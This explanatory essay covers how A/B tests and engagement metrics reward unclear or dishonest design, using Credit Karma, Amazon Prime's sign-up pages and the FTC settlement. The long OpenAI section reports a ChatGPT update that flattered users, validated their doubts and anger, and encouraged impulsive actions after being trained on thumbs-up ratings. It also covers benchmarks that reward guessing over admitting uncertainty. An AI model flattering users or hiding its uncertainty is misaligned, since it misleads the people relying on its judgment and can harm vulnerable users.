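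The claim of "excellent" odds was not perfectly honest either. If issuers refused almost a third of applicants for an offer, "excellent" was generous. A plain "about two in three people like you get this card" might have done worse than both claims, and the complaint does not mention testing a statement like that.

Credit Karma rejected the allegations. In *FTC Agreement Allows Company to Maintain Focus on Helping Members* (2022), it said that the term had applied to a small subset of its offers before April 2021 and that it settled to avoid disruption. According to the FTC, it agreed to pay $3 million. CBS News reported in *FTC sends $2.5 million to Credit Karma customers it says were deceived* that when the agency began sending money to customers in 2024, the company repeated its denial and added that it is not a lender and does not decide who gets a card.

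Credit Karma's interests match its members' only in part, though the company also argued that they match because it earns nothing when an issuer refuses a member. In an invented example, 1,000 members see each wording. "Excellent odds" leads 100 to apply, and issuers accept 75. "Pre-approved" leads 130 to apply, and issuers accept 90. Credit Karma collects 15 more commissions, while refusals rise from 25 to 40. The extra refusals do the company little harm, because the damage is to the applicants' credit scores. Some applicants did complain, and the FTC quotes a reply from the company's customer support: "If all you have is a good chance then we should call it that."

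### Why mild designs survive

In an experiment on dark patterns, Luguri and Strahilevitz offered a sample of Americans an identity-theft protection plan and varied how much people had to do to decline it. One group faced mild dark patterns, another faced aggressive ones, and a control group could decline easily. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but nobody was charged, and the researchers explained the deception afterwards.

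Strahilevitz (2022) reported to California's privacy regulator that 11% of the control group accepted the plan, and that mild dark patterns raised acceptance to 26% and aggressive ones to 42%. Counting participants who quit partway through as refusals gives rates of 11%, 25% and 37%.

The corrections imply that around 12% of people in the aggressive group quit, compared with perhaps 4% in the mild group. Among those who stayed, only the aggressive designs provoked a strong backlash. Visitors to a website would probably leave more readily than people who have agreed to finish a study.

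A company that counted only acceptances would choose the aggressive design, which wins even after the correction. But if the company sells the plan as an extra to existing customers, it also has to count the customers it loses. For every 100 people, the aggressive design gains about 12 more acceptances than the mild one and drives away about 8 more people. It is therefore the better choice only if losing a customer costs the company less than one and a half acceptances are worth. A bank or a phone company would rarely accept that trade. Any guardrail metric that tracks departures or complaints is likely to reveal these losses.

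The mild design more than doubles acceptances and provokes little backlash, so it is more likely to survive repeated testing. It may also do more harm in total, since a company can use it for years. Leaving a line about business income off a tax assistant's sign-up page is mild in the same way, because people reading the page have no reason to be angry yet.

### When the penalty is large

A seller loses most from honesty when it tells buyers something they did not know, in a form they can use. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026), a paper about AI systems that shop on people's behalf, contrasts two lines of earlier research on disclosure. In experiments with index funds, making the fees easier to find did not always lead people to choose the cheapest fund. Payday-loan customers, however, changed their behavior when researchers showed them in a clearer form how their borrowing fees would add up.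 StubHub's full prices were also easy to use, because buyers did not have to work out the total for each seat themselves.

The penalty can therefore be small whether or not buyers are being misled. The cinema lost nothing by showing its full price because its customers either knew about the surcharge or found out in time to leave. But a company would also lose nothing by adding a disclosure that nobody reads or understands. An A/B test of sales would show no difference in either case, although the ineffective disclosure would leave as many buyers misled as before.

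Sellers can also lose money when customers overlook a benefit. *Salience and (Non-)Buyer's Remorse* (Bodoh-Creed, Hickman and colleagues, 2026) models how people decide whether to subscribe. If customers made no mistakes, the subscription would raise profits by 5.72% over the best simple price per purchase. In practice, customers overlooked things and misjudged their future use, which eliminated nearly all of that gain. These figures come from a model, not a test of a clearer page, but they suggest that a company has much more reason to clear up confusion that keeps people from buying than confusion that leads them to buy.

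It also matters when customers learn the truth. The cinema's customers saw the total one page later and could easily leave. StubHub's saw it after they had picked out a seat for an event they wanted to attend, and many paid anyway. According to the FTC, Credit Karma's members didn't learn that they were not approved until after the credit check. The cinema result offers some reassurance about surcharges but very little about claims for an AI assistant's accuracy, because the assistant's users may never find out which answers were wrong.

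## What happened when Amazon tested clearer Prime sign-up pages?

StubHub's experiment shows how much revenue a clear page can cost, and a lawsuit against Amazon exposed how managers argued over a similar result. According to the FTC, Amazon tried clearer sign-up pages for Prime between 2018 and 2020, saw sign-ups fall and went back to the old designs. Amazon denied breaking the law and settled in September 2025 without admitting the allegations.

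Prime, which includes faster shipping and video streaming, costs $139 a year or $14.99 a month and has more than 200 million members, according to the Associated Press's *A jury will look at whether Amazon tricked customers into joining Prime* (2025). Many joined while buying something else. During checkout, Amazon showed non-members a page with a large orange button, which in May 2018 read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started a Prime trial that would turn into a paid membership, and shoppers who wanted to refuse had to find a less prominent link. According to the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025), the button enrolled shoppers even if they never finished their orders, and Amazon charged the card it already had. Shoppers who mistook the button for a delivery option might not know they had joined Prime.

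Business Insider first reported on the dispute inside Amazon in March 2022, using leaked documents. The fullest account is the FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief* (2023), which quotes internal emails and memos. The FTC chose those quotations to win a case, and nearly all the test results are blacked out in the public version. This section describes the events from 2018 to 2021 as the FTC alleges them.

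### The 2018 tests

In 2018, a team in Amazon's Prime division worked on a project called Lucent to make signing up clearer. The team concluded that the sign-up button did not tell shoppers they were joining Prime and that many missed the link to decline. The price and automatic renewal were also easy to overlook.

Amazon tried new wording on a small segment of US customers. The button became "Start your 30-day FREE trial", and the link "Continue without fast, free shipping" became "No Thanks". Amazon also stated the price and the automatic renewal outside the fine print.

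Sign-ups fell. The FTC gives a separate result for each change, but none are public, so outsiders can't tell which change reduced sign-ups the most. This matters because the changes addressed different problems. The new button showed people that they were starting a trial, while the price notice helped people who already knew that but had not seen the price. The reworded link added no facts and only made refusing feel less like a sacrifice.

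In September 2018, executives met to discuss how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. Researchers from Shopping Design, a separate group, wanted the clearer pages, but Prime's representatives opposed any change that would reduce subscriptions. The Prime division ended the project.

### The 2019 condition

Shopping Design then took the disagreement to Russell Grandinetti, a senior vice president. At a meeting in June 2019, he and the other executives read in a memo that "customers sign up without knowing they did" and that fixing this would reduce enrollment in the short term. Neil Lindsay, the executive in charge of Prime, raised the idea of making Prime as easy to decline as to join, which he called "scary".

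The FTC alleges that Grandinetti vetoed any change that would lower enrollment. He told the Prime division to improve the pages as much as it could "while not hurting signups".

That condition made sign-ups a guardrail metric, which made it almost impossible for an effective fix to pass. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 people a day join through the old page, 100 of them by mistake. A clearer page that prevents every mistake and loses nobody else brings in 900. To meet the condition, it would also have to attract 100 more people who wanted Prime, while a change that prevented no mistakes would pass easily.

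Grandinetti's role is disputed. The FTC says that he had authority over both groups, but Prime did not report directly to him until 2021.

### The 2020 launch and rollback

Marketers and researchers inside the Prime division revived the idea in 2020. They argued that clear pages would build customers' trust, and they asked executives whether Amazon would accept an initial loss of members. Lindsay agreed at first. In September, Amazon launched clearer pages in the United States. The pages showed the price, mentioned Prime or a free trial on the sign-up button, and had a "No thanks" button instead of a link.

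Prime's subscriber numbers fell, as its staff had predicted. By November, it was clear the changes would make Prime miss its financial goals. Lindsay and Jamil Ghani, the vice president who ran Prime, reviewed the results with other executives on December 3 and decided to restore the earlier pages permanently.

Less than two weeks later, a group of employees working on clarity asked Ghani and another executive to urgently reconsider the rollback. They acknowledged that it would improve growth figures but urged the company not to let the financial impact prevent a trustworthy design.

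Amazon therefore withdrew the pages within months, probably too soon to see any benefit from greater trust.

### Regulators step in

In January 2021, Ghani told Lindsay that the withdrawn changes had been close to the minimum improvement they wanted, but had hurt the business significantly. Lindsay asked for another memo. He said he might reach the same decision again, but he mentioned press attention and the risk of regulatory action. He also wanted to know how competitors handled sign-ups and cancellations. Prime's staff replied that abruptly making the sign-up page clearer would be a "shock to business performance".

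The FTC demanded information from Amazon on March 16, 2021. Lindsay and Ghani met another senior executive on May 6, and Amazon decided at that meeting, or as a result of it, to change both sign-up and cancellation. The FTC attributes the decision to its own pressure and that of European regulators. Yuan (2025) reports in *Amazon clarified Prime subscriptions after US FTC scrutiny, ex-researcher says* that a former Amazon researcher gave similar testimony at the trial.

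A small change to the cancellation pages shows how much the regulator could matter. A button labeled "Cancel My Benefits" led to another page without canceling anything. In 2021, Amazon renamed it "Continue to Cancel" in response to concerns from the European Commission. The US District Court for the Western District of Washington found that American customers did not get the clearer label until October 2022.

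The FTC counts four experiments with clearer pages, one each year from 2018 to 2021. But its detailed account describes only one set of tests, in 2018, and one launch, in 2020. In 2019 and early 2021, executives were arguing about results they already had. The evidence that clearer pages reduced sign-ups therefore comes from two rounds of changes, though sign-ups fell in both.

### Clarity debt

The Prime staff who proposed the 2020 launch thought Amazon had been judging clear pages unfairly. They wrote that the company had built up a "clarity debt" it needed to start reducing. Its experiments had focused on sign-ups and paid members and had compared changes with the existing, unclear page, so any change that removed a confusing element looked like a loss.

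The debt grows as mistaken members accumulate. If 100 people join by mistake each day, as in the invented example, and stay for an average of 180 days, the membership eventually includes

$$100 \times 180 = 18{,}000$$

people who never meant to join. A clear page gradually removes all 18,000 from the count, even if no willing member leaves. If managers have set next year's target by adding growth to the current total, they will miss it by even more. They could avoid this by resetting the baseline, but someone has to accept a bad year first.

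Few people in the Prime division had a reason to volunteer to make the sign-up pages clearer. Amazon judged the division largely by its number of subscribers, so a clearer page counted as a failure there. It counted as a success for Shopping Design, which Amazon judged partly by how many customer "frustrations" it eliminated. But Shopping Design had no authority to change the checkout pages, so the decision belonged to the Prime division.

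Clarity projects also did badly when Prime's staff ranked their work for the coming year. In a 2020 strategy memo, staff explained that these projects would "right size" the membership to people who had joined intentionally. This conflicted with work meant to increase total membership, and the projects had "inevitably" fallen below the cutoff. A project that would prevent more mistaken sign-ups therefore looked worse on this ranking.

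Amazon had information about mistaken sign-ups. It asked departing members why they were leaving, and one possible answer was that they had not meant to join. In September 2020, it estimated how many subscribers did not know they had Prime. It also studied people who called to say they had joined by accident, grouping them by how many times they had been charged before calling, up to twelve. The public complaint omits all the resulting figures.

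If the FTC's account is right, Amazon executives knowingly chose to keep the old page. They had learned from the tests how many sign-ups a clearer page would lose, and from employees which customers the old page was misleading. The way Amazon measured success made that decision easier, but the executives were still responsible for it.

However, some of the fall in sign-ups may have come from shoppers who would have been happy with Prime but clicked "No thanks" because it had become easier to find. According to the FTC, Lindsay told designers that even people who joined unknowingly would see what a great program it was and stay. Amazon could have checked this by comparing how much the extra members from the old page used Prime with how much other members used it, but no such comparison is public.

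### Amazon's defense

Amazon denied that it or its executives had done anything wrong. In its trial brief, it argued that some customer mistakes are inevitable in such a popular program and that "a small percentage" of confused customers did not prove a violation. Several employees testified that few people joined Prime unintentionally. A lawyer for the company told the jury that the FTC had "cherry-picked" internal documents, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Amazon Jury Trial Over FTC's Prime Cancellation Claims Opens* (2025).

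Even 2% of a program with 200 million members would be 4 million people. The FTC's own number is also unclear. Its lawyer told the jury that Amazon had enrolled more than 35 million people without their consent. Two days later, the FTC announced that an estimated 35 million had been affected by unwanted enrollment or by difficulty canceling, which is a broader group.

Amazon's spokesman also said that Prime was among the best-performing subscription programs in renewal rates and customer satisfaction, according to Entrepreneur's *A New Trial Will Determine If You Were 'Tricked'*. High satisfaction is evidence that most members value Prime. The renewal rate is weaker evidence, because Prime renews automatically, so members who don't know they have it renew too. Both averages could be high even if a minority of members had been misled.

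The company also argued that its designs matched or were clearer than those of other subscription services, according to Selyukh, Nickelsburg and McNichols in *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025). That may be a low standard, since the international review found dark patterns at three-quarters of subscription sellers. But the comparison may help explain why Amazon's executives thought their pages were acceptable, and familiar designs can be easier for customers to understand.

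Amazon objected that the law does not prescribe font sizes, colors or a number of clicks. In its brief, quoted in MediaPost's *Amazon, FTC Battle Over 'Dark Patterns'*, the company complained that the FTC had never said what would make its pages compliant. This is fair, since the law relies on words such as "clearly". It is less persuasive as an explanation for the rollback, because Amazon had already designed and launched pages that its own staff considered clearer.

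Some outside lawyers also doubted the sign-up allegations. The law firm Katten's commentary, *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*, calls them "insubstantial" and the evidence about cancellation far more compelling.

### The ruling of September 17, 2025

The FTC sued under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, a 2010 law on internet subscriptions that renew unless the customer cancels. It requires sellers to clearly disclose the main terms before collecting billing information, get customers' informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

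Days before the trial, Judge John Chun ruled that the law covered Prime and that Amazon had violated the part about timing. Amazon collected a shopper's payment details on one page and disclosed Prime's terms on a later one. The company argued that it showed the terms when it asked permission to use the card for Prime. The judge answered that the law requires disclosure *before* the seller obtains billing information, and concluded that no reasonable jury could side with Amazon on this point.

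This ruling concerned the order of the pages. None of the September 2020 changes that the FTC lists altered that order, so the ruling had little to do with the tests. Amazon could have kept its clearer wording and still broken this part of the law.

Judge Chun of the US District Court for the Western District of Washington left the jury to decide whether the pages were clear, whether customers had given informed consent and whether canceling was simple. There was evidence on both sides. Amazon called Prime "FREE" four times on one page, and on another it told shoppers they would save money by joining even when their orders already qualified for free shipping. But Amazon had expert testimony that its designs made customers more likely to notice the terms. The judge ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable if the jury found that Amazon had broken the law, and left Grandinetti's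 liability to be decided at trial.

Opening statements in the jury trial took place on September 23, and the parties announced a settlement on September 25. No court decided whether the old sign-up pages were deceptive or whether Amazon acted unlawfully when it withdrew the clearer ones.

### The $2.5 billion settlement

In the US District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025), Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty, put $1.5 billion into a fund for customers, and follow rules for its pages. Several of these rules closely resemble the changes it had launched and withdrawn five years earlier.

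| Part of the page | Before the 2018 tests | September 2020, later withdrawn | 2025 settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-up button | "Get FREE two-day shipping" | Mentioned "Prime" or "Free Trial" | Must refer to Prime membership |
| Way to decline | A link | A "No thanks" button | A clear option or button |
| Price | In the fine print | Visible outside the terms | Always on the sign-up page |
| Automatic renewal | In the fine print | No change listed by the FTC | Always on the sign-up page, with "renews" or a similar word |

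Amazon must also disclose all the main terms before it takes billing information, and let people cancel easily through the same medium they used to join. The settlement lasts ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion Over Prime Subscriptions*. It binds Lindsay and Ghani for three years, but they pay nothing themselves, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). The FTC's case against Grandinetti ended without an order against him.

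Amazon said that it and its executives had "always followed the law" (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*). It also said that the required pages were largely the same as those it had used for several years (California Insider, *Amazon to Pay $2.5 Billion to Settle FTC Claims*). This is compatible with the FTC's account that Amazon began making changes after the 2021 inquiry.

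To distribute the money, the parties used low Prime usage to identify people who had probably joined by mistake. Customers who signed up through one of the disputed pages between June 2019 and June 2025, and used no more than three benefits in any 12-month period, were to get their fees back automatically, up to $51, which is less than four monthly payments. People who had used up to ten benefits a year could apply by confirming that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel.

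This measure will include some people who joined deliberately and then forgot about Prime, and it will miss some who never meant to join. For example, a frequent shopper who enrolled by accident could easily use Prime shipping more than ten times a year without realizing she was paying for it, so she would get nothing.

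## How did A/B tests lead OpenAI to launch a flattering ChatGPT?

Amazon's A/B tests compared pages that designers had written, so its staff could identify the words that had been removed. In April 2025, OpenAI instead used an A/B test to choose between versions of the model behind ChatGPT. The winning version praised users' ideas whether or not they were good, and OpenAI withdrew it within days of launching it.

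Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Hill and Valentino-DeVries described the same events in the New York Times that November, in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), after the newspaper had interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree but differ on how clearly staff had identified the problem before the launch.

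### Four checks before a launch

OpenAI was updating GPT-4o, the model people got by default when they opened ChatGPT. It put candidates through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran the model on fixed sets of problems in areas such as math, coding and chat.
- Safety evaluations could block a launch. They concentrated on harm that a malicious user might do, and also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.
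- In spot checks, which staff called "vibe checks", experienced employees talked with the model to judge whether it behaved as the company wanted.
- In small A/B tests, OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used the results mostly to track its progress and did not normally stop a launch because of them. It had no launch test for sycophancy. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

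OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery. In February 2025, The Decoder reported that the company wanted future models to act like "a firm sounding board" instead of a "sponge that doles out praise". Two months later, staff had no measurement of whether a new model met that standard.

### Training on thumbs-up ratings

OpenAI trains its models using several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. For the April update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including some to the chatbot's memory, together weakened the primary signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

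Some made-up scores show how this can happen. A user asks about a poor business idea, and the model can give a candid answer or a flattering one. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while the flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight *w* in the total and the primary signal has the rest, training favors flattery when

$$0.6(1-w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1-w) + 0.5w, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{1}{3}.$$

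At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still wins, by 0.74 to 0.66. If a second change with the same effect raises the weight to 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. An engineer who tested either change alone would still see the candid answer win. OpenAI tested many adjustments separately before combining them, and it says that each of the April changes had looked beneficial on its own.

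Users' preferences had shaped GPT-4o before April, too. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025) reposts a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues on how OpenAI trained the model. ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI used their choices as training data. Early versions that relied heavily on this method improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public site where visitors choose between two models' answers. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, some staff had warned that relying too much on users' choices could make the model unsafe.

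OpenAI trained the model on users' approval and then used their approval to judge whether the training had worked. The A/B test was therefore unlikely to catch a shift toward flattery that users' ratings had produced.

### HH and the testers who objected

When Nick Turley, who later became head of ChatGPT, brought in an audience measurement company in early 2023, some of his colleagues at OpenAI asked why usage should matter. By April 2025, OpenAI treated the share of people returning each day or week as an important measure of success.

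Engineers had made many candidates for the April update, and OpenAI ran A/B tests on the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing four employees, that users preferred the responses of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The size of HH's lead is not public, so outsiders can't tell how much usage OpenAI would have given up by choosing another candidate.

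Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off. The model pushed too hard to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

OpenAI wrote that testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some had been more concerned about a change in tone and style. But three employees told the Times that the Model Behavior team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be true if the discussion never became a formal test finding. If the employees are right, part of the company had already identified the problem that the A/B test missed, which matters when judging the launch.

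OpenAI launched a model that users liked but a few specialist testers did not, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was less foolish than it now looks, since experts' hunches about products are often wrong. But the testers could notice flattery that user ratings were unlikely to pick up, because a user who believes ChatGPT when it calls her plan brilliant has no reason to press thumbs-down.

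### Launch and withdrawal

OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday, April 25. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality." Users soon complained of absurd flattery. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI found that the model also validated people's doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

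Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first explanation, said that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

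Two things may explain why the public objected to HH when test users had liked it. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not have been typical, so HH could have remained popular on average. People in the test also judged answers to their own questions, and someone who is told that her idea is excellent may believe it until she sees other people online getting the same praise for silly ideas.

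The rollback removed only some of the flattery. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, but Altman had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic, and that included GG. The company kept GG because it did not want to lose its gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI probably also used GG as the control. If so, even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

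### What kind of honesty lost

The HH test penalized candor in the chatbot's answers, such as telling a user that her business plan has a serious flaw. It did not compare chatbots with and without a notice about their limits. OpenAI's website had a small warning that "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and nothing in either account suggests that the test changed it.

This candor is still part of honest expectation-setting, because someone who asks for an opinion has to decide how far to rely on it. If ChatGPT praises good and bad plans alike, its praise gives her no information, but she can't tell that from one conversation. The general warning hardly helps, because she would have to think to apply it to a compliment she wants to believe. The episode is therefore good evidence that an A/B test can select against frank answers, but not that users would abandon a chatbot for displaying a clearer warning.

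Some of the damage was also too rare for a small test to detect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, though OpenAI and some others say it remains unclear to what extent AI causes such crises. After a later model came out, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a test group of 10,000 people would include seven such users. If a new model doubled that to 14, the difference would be about one and a half times the standard error, too little to rule out chance. In spring 2025, OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it would not have had even these counts.

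### What OpenAI promised

In its May 2025 post, OpenAI said it would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It committed to blocking launches based on indirect measurements or testers' judgment, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to spot checks.

OpenAI admitted that its release notes had said too little about the April update, and it also promised to explain known limitations whenever it announced an incremental update. Until then, the main thing users had heard about HH was Altman's message that its personality was better.

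Anyone can check the promise about limitations by reading the notes for each update. The promise to block launches is much harder to verify, because the public doesn't hear about models that are held back, and a launch doesn't reveal whether testers objected. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists truthfulness and sycophancy among the topics of its targeted evaluations, so the kind of test that was missing in April 2025 now exists. It's unclear whether a bad result would stop the launch of a popular model.

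In December 2025, executives overruled employees who had asked to delay GPT-5.2 so that the company could improve it, according to the Wall Street Journal report. The report does not say that sycophancy was among the employees' concerns, so the decision did not necessarily break the promise.

### GPT-5 and the pressure to grow

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and described it as "less effusively agreeable" than GPT-4o. The new model was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems.

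Many users disliked GPT-5 and called it cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Platformer reported a large backlash against the launch and OpenAI's decision to cut off the older models immediately. Altman soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

People may have objected to GPT-5 for reasons other than its honesty. It differed from its predecessor in tone as well as in its willingness to disagree, and it replaced a familiar product overnight. Someone can miss a friendly manner without wanting false praise. OpenAI has since tried to offer that manner separately. Fortune (2026) reported, when users were pleading with the company to keep GPT-4o, that newer models let them choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. This could satisfy many of them without reducing accuracy, provided that a warmer model doesn't also become more agreeable.

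Managers saw the complaints as a growth problem. In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". He said the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI had used the same label that spring for its effort to deal with sycophancy.

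OpenAI could reach its target of 5% more daily users without flattery, for example with faster answers or better search. But daily return was one of the measures on which HH had won, and a team with a deadline has a reason to launch whatever raises that measure. The memo's other goals are not public, so they may have included a guardrail metric for sycophancy.

In December, Altman went further and declared a "code red". In his memo, he asked for "better use of user signals" in training and said that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings like LM Arena, where Google's Gemini 3 had just overtaken it. The same kinds of signal had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic, but they had also been very good for business. One person who had worked on the model called their effect on daily use a "'wow' bump".

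Altman thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of the method, according to the report that Low reposted. OpenAI said it had adjusted its training so that user feedback would not have too much influence, and a spokeswoman said it balanced this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. This is a reasonable remedy if the balance holds. In the example with made-up scores, a weight of 0.2 on user ratings did no harm. But OpenAI does not publish the weight it gives user feedback, and a company trying to climb a ranking based on users' preferences will be tempted to raise it.

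Fortune (2025) reported that the December memo also delayed OpenAI's plans for advertising. Advertising would strengthen the incentive to prolong conversations, because longer chats leave room for more ads, while subscribers pay the same however long they chat.

### Do return visits show usefulness?

OpenAI says it does not try to hold people's attention. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came for, and that less time in the product was often a sign of success. But it also said that it watched whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, because this showed that ChatGPT was "useful enough to come back to".

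Return visits are a better measure than time spent. Kohavi and colleagues recommended a similar one, sessions per user, after the Bing bug. Someone looking for a train timetable can tell whether the search engine found it, so she has good reason to return to one that works. But someone who wants an opinion of her novel can't check the answer this way. She may return because the advice was good or because she enjoyed the praise, and the visit counts the same either way. OpenAI had to withdraw HH even though its users came back more often.

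Very frequent use can also be a warning sign. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use may have harmed them, or lonely people may turn to a chatbot more often. Either way, a rise in daily visits could include people who are doing badly.

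In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI acknowledged part of the difficulty, saying it had changed how it used feedback and was working on measures of long-term usefulness that went beyond whether someone "liked the answer in the moment". Two months later, the growth target in Turley's memo was still the number of daily users.

### The Model Spec in 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI pointed to a commitment in its Model Spec to optimize responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". But if the company takes a return visit as a sign of usefulness, it can count almost any extra use as beneficial, including the kind that HH produced.

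OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. This covers much of what an honest AI product should tell its users. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should also avoid telling people what it thinks they want to hear.

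OpenAI's updated Model Spec comes close to describing what went wrong with HH. OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" will fail in the cases where people need its abilities most, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI also wants the model to consider how a user might respond to information she has overlooked, while leaving the decision to her. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows AI policy, considers the new document similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

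He also contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasizes character and virtue more. Whichever kind of document a company writes, it still has to choose the primary metric for its A/B tests, and OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows that this choice can override the written policy.

OpenAI has begun to publish its own evaluations of how closely its models follow the policy. It reports overall compliance in the mid-to-high 80s for its later GPT-5 models, and improvement on honesty and transparency. Part of the gain arises because OpenAI judged older models by rules it wrote after training them, but it believes much of the improvement is real. The evaluations use a small number of representative scenarios, so they may miss flattery that appears only in long conversations or when the chatbot remembers a user. OpenAI says its models "do not yet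 fully reflect" the Spec, partly because training can accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it.

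## Do users reward AI systems that hide their limits?

OpenAI's test of HH compared whole models, so it could not show how much of HH's popularity came from flattery. Researchers can better estimate such effects by changing one feature of a chatbot's replies and keeping the rest the same. Their experiments suggest that people have less confidence in an answer when the chatbot expresses uncertainty, and that they prefer advice that supports their side. There is much less evidence about warnings and disclaimers. Most of the studies recorded what people thought or intended, not what they did.

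### Answers that admit doubt

Suppose the tax assistant's best guess is that a user can deduct her home office, and the guess has a 40% chance of being right. It can tell her "You can deduct this" or add that it isn't sure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much such wording matters.

Researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 exam or trivia questions each, along with an AI model's answers and explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers also calculated the model's own confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which ordinary users never see.

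In the first experiment, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. They generally overestimated the models' accuracy on the exam questions, and they had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer picked at random, a participant would have rated the right one higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities would have ranked the pair correctly 75–78% of the time. So the models contained useful information about their own reliability, but their explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

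In the second experiment, the researchers had the models state that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". For all three models, participants' confidence fell as the wording became more doubtful. It rose when the explanation was longer, even though the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. Participants judged the reliability of these answers better than participants who had read the default explanations. But they did not answer more exam questions correctly, because most of them knew too little about the subjects. Across the exam experiments, participants went along with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Unlike the participants,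 a user of the tax assistant can take a doubtful answer to an accountant.

Long, confident answers seem more reliable to people than equally accurate answers that admit doubt. This is a worry for a company running A/B tests, because the confident version will win if users rate answers by how reliable they seem. Steyvers and colleagues did not test whether it would win, since they never asked which assistant people preferred or would use again. A person might trust one answer less but think better of the assistant for warning her. The study also used early models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o), though its finding is mainly about how people read.

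### Why benchmarks reward guessing

Long before customers see a model, its developers compare it with others on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that these tests penalize models for admitting uncertainty. Three of the paper's four authors worked at OpenAI.

Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's guess has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

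$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p,$$

and the expected score for "I don't know" is zero. Guessing therefore never does worse, and it does better whenever there is any chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about one chance in 365 of being right, so on an ordinary benchmark, guessing still has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance, which scores zero.

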